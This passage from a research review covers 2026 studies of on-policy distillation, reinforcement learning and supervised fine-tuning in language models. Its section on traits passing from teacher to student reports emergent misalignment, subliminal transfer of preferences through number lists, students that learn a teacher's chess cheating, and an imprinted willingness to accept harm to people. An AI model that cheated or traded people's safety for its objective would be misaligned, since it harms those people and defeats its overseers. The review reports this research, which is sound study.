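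Many of the answers were unfinished for reasons other than failed mathematics. Among the unfinished answers from the students in the table, 21% to 30% contained the correct value, compared with 4% to 5% that contained the answer to an unrelated problem. The correct value typically first appeared within about the first fifth of the answer, and the student then wrote tens of thousands more characters. When forced to stop and answer, the instruction-trained model was right 36% of the time on problems it had usually solved before distillation and 5% of the time on problems it had never solved.

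Small students therefore learned more mathematics than their low scores in thinking mode suggest. On problems that a student answered both before and after distillation, its accuracy rose by 11 to 19 percentage points.

### Students that passed their teachers

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found that a student can outperform its teacher during on-policy distillation and then lose much of its lead. They used simulated tasks that take many actions, including text-based household jobs (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The students were the small Gemma-4-E4B, with a 31-billion-parameter teacher, and Qwen3.5-2B, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher.

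| Student and benchmark | Before | Best checkpoint | End of training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 42.4 |

The best checkpoint beat the teacher in five of the six cases. Choosing that checkpoint by its test score inflates its result slightly, but chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point lead on ALFWorld. By the end of training, both students' averages over the three benchmarks were within about a point of their teachers'.

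At their peaks on ALFWorld, both students solved 57% of the tasks their teachers usually failed, while still solving over 90% of the tasks their teachers usually solved.

### Repair and erosion

Zhong and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two effects of the same training signal. They call them repair, in which the student learns good actions from the teacher, and erosion, in which it loses good actions that the teacher disfavours. Their method uses forward KL over the whole vocabulary, on text the student wrote. Its gradient has a simple form. If the student gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q(v)$, then

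$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - q(v)$$

where $z_v$ is the student's logit, its raw score for the token. Training moves the logit against the gradient. A token at 0.1 for the student and 0.8 for the teacher therefore gets an upward push of 0.7, while one at 0.9 for the student and 0.3 for the teacher gets a downward push of 0.6. The gradient contains nothing about whether the student completed the task, so training suppresses a good action that the teacher dislikes just as it would a mistake.

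In one task, the Qwen student had to heat an apple. Over 15 updates, the probability that it would go to the microwave rose from about 1 in 10,000 to 87%. The probability that it would then heat the apple fell from 82% to 58%, because the teacher assigned that action a probability of only 8%. The student now usually succeeded, since the first change had so far helped more than the second had hurt. After performance peaked, the harm outweighed the benefit. Within five updates, the average probability of actions that had worked but that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 36% to 12%.

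Zhong and colleagues show with a two-decision example how this can take a student past its teacher. A task succeeds only if the model makes both decisions correctly. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83, or 68.9%, of attempts. The student starts with 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, which gives 9.9%. Each probability then moves towards the teacher's at a rate

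$$\dot p_i = \lambda_i\,p_i(1-p_i)(q_i-p_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how fast the student learns decision $i$. If the student learns the weak decision 40 times as fast as the strong one, the weak one approaches 83% while the strong one is still near 99%. Success peaks at 82.0%, close to 0.99 × 0.83. The strong decision then slowly declines towards 83%, and success falls back to 68.9%.

The distillation loss falls throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not see the decline. In this example, overshoot can't happen if the student starts below the teacher on both decisions, because it then approaches the teacher from below on both. Zhong and colleagues chose the 40-fold difference for illustration, so the example shows that the mechanism can work but not how large the effect should be.

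Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD) ignores the teacher on an action if the student completed the task and the teacher gives that action a lower probability than the student did. If the action's probability has dropped below 50%, SPOD also pushes it back up. The teacher still corrects everything else. On ALFWorld, the Gemma student finished at 88.9% and the Qwen student at 91.0%, both above the best checkpoints from ordinary distillation. Ignoring the teacher on these actions accounted for most of the gain.

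SPOD requires a signal showing which attempts succeeded, so the student learns from outcomes as well as from its teacher. Zhong and colleagues compared it with GRPO, which used the same signal without a teacher, and SPOD scored 5.5 points higher on average for Qwen.

### Whether the tasks explain the difference

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhong and colleagues compared their students with the teachers, but did not measure how many tasks each student could have solved in dozens of attempts before training. Their results therefore can't directly refute the claim that a student is limited to what it could already solve in that many attempts, but they do make the claim doubtful for these tasks. The Qwen student scored zero on ALFWorld's cleaning, heating and cooling tasks before training, and solved 74% to 87% of them at its peak.

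The teacher's performance clearly does not limit the student's on ALFWorld, likely because a household job depends on a handful of decisions and a large model can be consistently bad at one of them. For example, the Gemma teacher completed only 36% of the cleaning tasks, while the student reached 74%. In competition mathematics, a small student is less likely to be better than its teacher at any step, so it may have no strengths to combine with the teacher's. The students in *Solving Without Stopping* improved early in training and then levelled off, with no comparable peak.

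The two studies also used different KL directions. Forward KL over the whole vocabulary can teach a student an action it almost never takes, as with the microwave, while scoring only the student's own tokens can't do this directly. But when Zhong and colleagues tried reverse KL with Qwen on ALFWorld, the student still scored 82.5%, above its teacher. So the KL direction is unlikely to be the main reason, though only an experiment that ran both methods on both kinds of task could settle it.

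### When a better teacher gives worse lessons

On-policy distillation can also fail because the teacher does not suit the student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate Qwen3-1.7B-Base student with each of four teachers. The teacher that was best at mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way.

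They propose checking a teacher's informativeness, which is the average token score $A_t$ on the student's correct answers minus the average on its incorrect ones. Informativeness stayed negative for the failed teacher, meaning that incorrect answers had the higher average token score. For the most successful teacher, it began negative but became positive during training.

That can't be the only cause of failure. Li, Zuo and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model also distilled from R1, but the smaller model learned nothing useful. When the teacher was instead a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved from the same starting point as the student, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. Yet both teachers usually scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, the unsuccessful teacher about 75% of the time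 and the successful one about 73%.

Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that the failed teacher's scores pushed different tokens in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this. They also think the teacher had nothing new to teach the student because both were trained on the same data. When they used this teacher to train the RL-improved model, that model fell back to roughly its pre-RL level, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than the RL-improved model.

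SFT can narrow the mismatch. In another experiment, Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a student on 200,000 of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. This student learned more steadily and ended with a higher score than one that skipped the SFT. The student had to learn some of how the teacher writes before it could benefit from the corrections.

Even a suitable teacher becomes less helpful as an answer gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over the student's answers partway through. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Ross and colleagues' better bound assumes that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and this teacher mostly couldn't in long answers. The experiment used only answers of more than 16,000 tokens, which may have been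 unusually hard to correct.

Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the score could still improve without better answers when training averaged the token scores over an answer. Suppose a wrong answer of 100 tokens has a total score of −20, or −0.2 per token. If the student adds 900 harmless tokens that score zero, the average rises to −0.02. In some runs, answers grew until they reached the length limit. In others, the student wrote a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, then stopped. Limiting extreme token scores prevented both problems.

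*Solving Without Stopping* added up the token scores and divided by a constant, so averaging can't explain why its students kept generating text.

Wang, Li and colleagues report that on competition mathematics, on-policy distillation improved students quickly but then levelled off or declined, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. RL improved them more slowly but for longer. Their alternative, Distilled RL, uses the teacher only to assign credit among the tokens in a successful answer. Like SPOD, it uses the outcome to determine when to apply the teacher's signal. Distilled RL raised Qwen3-4B's average from 46.3 to 59.0, three points more than on-policy distillation did.

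### Whether reinforcement learning goes further

A teacher's corrections may mostly make a student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL with a checker usually didn't take models further either, although it leaves them free to find solutions that no teacher wrote. They compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

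In one run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Base models could also solve almost all the problems that their RL-trained versions could solve. Lucky guesses explain little of this overlap. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

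By contrast, a student distilled on R1's written answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Written answers can contain steps the student would never have tried, whereas RL can only reinforce what the student samples. On-policy distillation behaved more like RL. When Wang, Wang and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts, the base model roughly caught up with the versions distilled on-policy.

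Later work supports a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that base models often write longer answers, so a tight length limit can create a crossover or hide one. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter RL models fell slightly behind their starting models somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. RL therefore does not always narrow a model's reach, though this does not show that RL widens it.

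Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined whether RL had widened the range of problems that 20 released models could solve. The paper divided their gains in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the length limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, just 3.5% of those successes held up. All 20 models started from models that already reasoned at length, so earlier training may have left RL less to add.

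RL may improve accuracy by changing a small number of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a 4-billion-parameter base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, but used the RL-trained version's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of RL's gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. RL's better choices therefore don't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though running both models at every token takes a lot of compute.

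There is also evidence in favour of RL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, whose developers argued that long RL training could let a model solve some problems that its base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. But ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model is one of the two that fell behind in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* when allowed many attempts per problem, so any new solutions did not raise the total number of those competition problems it could solve.

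*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding partial progress raised the rate of a behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, where rewarding only complete success had failed. This shows that better rewards can make RL work when successes are rare. It doesn't show that RL can go beyond the base model's reach as Yue and colleagues measure it, because a behaviour with a probability of 0.5% would appear at least once in 256 attempts 72% of the time.

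The clearest cases of new ability involve combining old ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions $f$ and $g$ separately, then learned through RL to compute the unseen composition $f(g(x))$. Qu argues that the effect of RL depends on whether a model has the component skills and whether it ever samples a complete solution. Some small models in Qu's experiments could carry out every step but learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of SFT on combined steps led to a few successes, and RL then improved the models substantially.

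These studies used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they can't rule out that leading companies' much larger RL runs find solutions their base models would practically never write. For a small student, though, Qu's result suggests training first on a teacher's written solutions, so that the student can sometimes solve new kinds of problem, then using RL or on-policy distillation to make it solve them reliably.

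## Traits that pass from teacher to student without being taught

Student models have acquired preferences, skills and attitudes to risk from training text about unrelated subjects. A model that only stored its training examples could not do this, so SFT can generalise widely, though not always in ways its users want. How strongly it generalises depends heavily on the model and the training set-up, and some of the reported effects are weaker than they first appear.

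### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misaligned in general, so that it behaves badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work on "emergent misalignment" and a follow-up by Turner and colleagues, who saw the effect across several model families and sizes. In a related case, models trained on old-fashioned names for birds sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period when those names were in use.

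The misalignment is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied between test questions. They also found that the model's internal activations before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. How a model generalises therefore seems to depend partly on what it was like before that training. Changing the learning schedule produced no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

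Someone who reads insecure code can at least see that something is wrong with it. In other experiments, the training text looks harmless.

### Preferences carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning" in 2025. In one example, a teacher model is given a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that could refer to the trait. A fresh copy of the same model is trained on the lists with ordinary SFT, and afterwards it names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. A control student is trained on lists from a teacher that had no such prompt.

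Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per trait and added new traits. In one case, a Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

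The effect often failed to appear. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the matching lists, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait. Training on the animal lists also reduced Qwen's share of valid one-word answers from about 99% to 50%, so it affected more than the choice of animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that such tests can't distinguish a student that prefers owls from one that has only become more likely to mention them.

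### When subliminal learning works

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. SFT on those numbers gives the student a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Reversing the learned shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, the steering vector did not change the original model's preferences, and students did not acquire a preference for these animals either.

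A steering vector from one model means little in another, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between different base models. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weak transfer between models that did not share starting weights, pre-training data, size or architecture. They trained many small Pythia models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than that of any control.

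| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between different models, but sharing a model makes a big difference when the student trains on written numbers. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. On-policy distillation depended less on a shared model, and passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

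Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt, so a trait seen under one prompt may not appear under another. One student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary, though their model had only 160 million parameters.

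Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Students can also acquire more than the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher that favoured one colour often became more likely to name related colours too.

### Skills and bad habits

A model can already say that it likes owls, so learning to say it more often is a modest change. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether skills can pass in the same way. The researchers trained copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters, which raised accuracy from 27.3% to over 95%. These teachers then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to letters or spelling.

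SFT on one teacher's answers raised the counting accuracy of a fresh copy of the original model to 44.1%. With LoRA limited to certain parts of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. Training on an untrained teacher's answers left accuracy at 26.6%, so additional training alone can't explain the gain. The student that reached 59.8% was also right 11.1% of the time on counts higher than any its teacher had trained on, where the original model was almost never right. The skill did not pass to a model from another family.

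An entirely new skill was harder to transfer. In another test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text picked up the answer format, but its predictions were worse than always giving the average. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities did better. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

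Undesirable behaviour can pass through harmless text too. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at chess and trained students on its probabilities for number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered teachers towards unsafe behaviour and distilled students using only benign data. They measured transfer ratios of up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and about 0.3 for Llama-2.

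### Broad abilities and rarely triggered behaviour

Some traits pass more easily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark-related knowledge, which affects many answers, with a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They trained teachers on benchmark questions, had them write 3,000 number sequences, and trained four students on those sequences with SFT.

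The students' average score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 26.3% to 29.4%. This is weak evidence, since guessing would score 25% and the teachers had trained on the test questions themselves. The researchers also trained the smallest Qwen student on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Its score rose by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 with the teacher trained on the test questions, a difference of three questions out of 198.

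The result on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is more convincing because the teachers had trained only on a separate set of questions. The same student improved from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on numbers from one of these teachers, but fell to 47.4% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The two Gemma students barely changed, however, and most of the results come from a single training run.

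The triggered behaviour did not pass through sampled text in these experiments, but it often passed when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad change in the teacher affects its output almost everywhere, while a conditional one changes it little unless the condition occurs. Dubiński and colleagues got a conditional behaviour to pass partially through sampled text by using far more examples than they needed with probabilities.

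### Imprinting an attitude to harm

Number sequences are artificial training data. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, instead used correct answers to ordinary reasoning questions, and their students had different base models from the teachers. Tang and Yen first trained copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that each ended in a decision. One copy learned to accept a risk of harm, and another learned to avoid it.

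The researchers measured this attitude with ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided harm in 51% of cases, the harm-accepting copy in 25% and the harm-avoiding copy in 56%. The two copies' general abilities and refusals of harmful requests did not change significantly.

Each teacher then answered the same science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. The training data contained no refusals or harmful requests. The table shows how often the students avoided harm on ManagerBench.

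| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same ordering. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the students of the two altered teachers was 27.7 points, almost as large as the 31.4-point gap between the teachers themselves.

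Teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B had weaker effects. The Ministral-8B student still followed the expected order, but with smaller differences. Qwen2.5-7B avoided more harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher than from the harm-accepting one, but its result with the original teacher did not consistently fall between the two. With Granite, the choice of teacher made little difference. The two altered Mistral teachers differed by 27 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers, so a smaller gap between teachers probably isn't the main reason for the weaker effects.

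Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also passed up more actions that posed no risk to people, and the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether students complied with openly harmful requests. The students therefore did not become uniformly safer or less safe.

Much of the attitude came from the roughly 2% of positions where the other teacher would have chosen a different token, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect. When Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the answers, a gap remained in all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student.

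On-policy distillation also passed on the teacher's attitude to harm, even though the students wrote all the text. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers and 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. With the original teacher, the rate was 35.5%, so almost all of this smaller gap came from the harm-accepting teacher lowering the student's rate.

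The effect of later safety training depended on the method. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made students avoid more harm, but the harm-accepting teacher's influence persisted. Its Qwen2.5-7B student reached 39.3% harm avoidance, compared with 52.1% for the original teacher's student. SFT on safety data reduced both students' harm avoidance to about 3%.

### Inheriting a specialist's losses

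Students can also lose abilities that their teacher has lost. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B as specialists in chemistry, physics, and translation for languages with little available text. The specialists learned from questions and answers without reasoning, then wrote their own reasoning, which the researchers filtered. The researchers then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the filtered output, using the same settings for each. In chemistry, the specialist's training affected its student's scores.

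| Model | Chemistry tasks used in training | Other chemistry tests | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Specialist with every layer trained | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Its student | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Specialist with selected layers trained | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Its student | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

Across 27 such measurements, the rank correlation between specialists and students was 0.957. This figure overstates how much the students inherited, because it pools tests of very different difficulty, and hard tests are hard for both models. A stricter check that compared whole score profiles within each field still found a match that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.009).

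A further experiment makes a causal link more likely. Tu and colleagues penalised the chemistry specialist for drifting from the original model. As they strengthened the penalty, its score on the chemistry tasks fell from 39.4 to 22.4 and its score on other subjects rose from 30.0 to 36.1. Its students' scores also fell on chemistry, from 37.6 to 24.7, and rose on other subjects, from 28.6 to 36.2. Students also inherited losses from a specialist in another model family.

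Some of this damage is visible in the training text, unlike a preference hidden in numbers. The chemistry specialist with every layer trained wrote an average of 233 words of reasoning, compared with about 2,500 for Qwen3-8B, so its student had much less reasoning to learn from. Even so, students scored higher than their own specialist teachers in 12 of the 27 measurements.

### Toxicity, stereotyping and privacy

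*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looks for side effects in publicly available reasoning models by comparing models trained to reason through SFT, distillation or RL with ordinary instruction-following models. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Measure (%) | Ordinary models | SFT | Distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
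| Toxicity, prompt forbidding it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 13.8 | 20.9 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 14.4 |

In the privacy test, the model saw examples of refusing requests for personal details and was then asked for such details. Ordinary models leaked them in 22.4% of cases, distilled models in 5.1% and SFT models in 82.7%. But the SFT models also refused 82.7% of harmless ethics questions, which ordinary models almost never refused. The SFT models seem to have lost much of their ability to judge when to refuse, rather than simply becoming more permissive.

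These results don't reliably show which method is safest, because the models also differed in their training data. One of the RL models, DeepScaleR, started from a student of R1, so some of its stereotyping may predate RL. The distilled models include DeepSeek's students of R1, which also learned through SFT, so the SFT objective alone can't explain why one group leaked personal details so much more often than the other.

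## Can better training data make up for weak generalisation?

Models trained with the same SFT loss can differ greatly, so a developer may be able to improve generalisation by choosing better examples. Varied prompts and long chains of thought helped in the experiments on games and mathematics. Researchers have also tested whether it matters if examples are correct, how often a model sees them, who wrote them, and whether they state a general principle.

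### Correct answers and sound reasoning

Developers often discard a teacher's solution if its final answer is wrong. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Shape of Thought*. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, write solutions to training problems, then trained smaller models on solutions with correct final answers, solutions with wrong ones, or solutions written by people. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Gemma-2-2B solved after each kind of training.

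| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | not available | 16 | 36 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers beat training on human solutions wherever the researchers could compare them. The two-point lead on MATH is only ten problems, and each score is the best from a training run, so chance could explain it. Chance is much less likely to explain the 11-point lead on GSM8K, or the 20-point lead there with Llama-3.1-8B.

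A solution can still be useful when its final answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six of them. They also read ten with right answers, of which four were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the teacher counted some course combinations more than once and still arrived at the correct total.

They also think that students learn more easily from text resembling their own. When the teacher paraphrased the human solutions to MATH problems, Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. This was the larger model's best result with any dataset. But the base model found the paraphrases only slightly more predictable than the originals, so clearer explanations may account for some of the gain.

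Training data can be easy for a student model to predict and still make it worse at maths. The researchers had the teacher write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. These were about as easy for Gemma-2-2B to predict as good solutions, and much easier than human-written ones. But training on them lowered its MATH score from 12% to 8%. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed and the rest had correct answers, it scored 18%.

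A high score doesn't prove that a student learned the reasoning in its examples. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems answered 82% of familiar school mathematics problems correctly but never wrote a valid chain of reasoning. They may have reasoned usefully in their internal activations. But the gap between correct answers and valid reasoning widened as problems became deeper than those in training, so a test on familiar problems can miss a weakness that appears on deeper ones.

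### Repeating a small set of examples

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear harm from training on long chains of thought with wrong final answers. The paper's main result concerns repetition. The researchers gave each model 51,200 updates on one example each, and varied how many different examples those updates covered. The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The last column shows how often Olmo3-7B's top prediction matched the actual token in a sample of the training answers.

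| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens matched by Olmo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

A model that matches every token in its training answers would reproduce them word for word if it always chose its most probable token. Olmo3-7B had therefore memorised its examples verbatim, while its score on new problems had more than doubled. Repeating examples also caused less forgetting on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than training once on more examples. But repetition eventually harmed the two Qwen models, especially the smaller one.

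Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. After one pass through 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its GPQA answers, and 43% of those were correct. After 16 passes through 3,200 examples, it finished 99%, and 41% of those were correct. It may have become a little better at science, since the few questions it finished at first were probably easier than average. But the rise in its total score, from 13% to 40%, greatly overstates how much it improved at science.

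Repetition did not compensate for a weak teacher. In a separate experiment, Olmo3-7B was trained on mathematics solutions written by either Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-8B. After 6,400 updates, its best average score was 21.6 with the smaller teacher and 26.1 with the larger one. With four times as many updates, its score rose to 35.5 with the larger teacher but fell slightly to 20.8 with the smaller one.

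### Choosing the teacher and the questions

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts*, the most systematic study of these choices. In most of them, they changed one step in preparing the data, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks.

| Choice | Options compared | Average scores |
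|---|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | Best / worst | 38.8 / 21.6 |
| Number of programming sources combined | 2 / 16 | 41.3 / 36.4 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B / DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 / 41.6 |
| Answers per science question | 16 / 1 | 36.2 / 35.0 |
| Selection of mathematics answers | Random / checked by a GPT model | 41.6 / 40.0 |

The source of the questions mattered most. Selecting harder questions, or questions to which another model gave long answers, also helped. Checking the answers did not help, which fits the results from Chandra's and Kopiczko's teams. Collecting 16 answers to each question made little difference when the total number of examples stayed the same, but it was an easy way to enlarge the dataset.

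QwQ-32B was the better teacher even though R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions. QwQ-32B belongs to the same model family as the student, so its writing may have been easier to learn from, but Guha and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Yu and colleagues describe research in which accuracy rose and then fell as the training solutions got longer. The best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

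Guha and colleagues prefer a few good data sources, while Lin and colleagues found that varied prompts are essential, but they tested different things. Lin and colleagues varied the rules and tested whether models could follow new ones. Guha and colleagues used the OpenThoughts benchmarks, which resemble the training questions. A developer who selects data using these benchmarks could therefore discard variety that would help when instructions change.

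The finished dataset had 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1. It also scored two points more than the best RL-trained model of similar size in the comparison. On a 2025 mathematics competition that was not used to design the dataset, it scored 42.7, compared with 25.0 for DeepSeek's student. Better data improved its problem-solving much more than its performance on specialist questions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, it scored only 10.2, while DeepSeek's student scored 12.4.

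### Teaching the rule as well as the solution

A worked solution shows how a rule is used, but not always when it applies. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often ignore a theorem's conditions. When asked whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to a triangle, models were more likely to answer yes if the question included the words "right angle", even if the triangle had no right angle.

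They therefore rewrote the MATH and GeoQA training sets as descriptions of theorems. Each description states the theorem's conditions, gives counterexamples, and explains how terms such as "base" and "height" correspond to parts of a figure. Other examples combine several theorems into a longer argument. The table compares training on these descriptions with ordinary SFT on problems and solutions. GeoQA tests geometry with diagrams, but the theorem training used only text.

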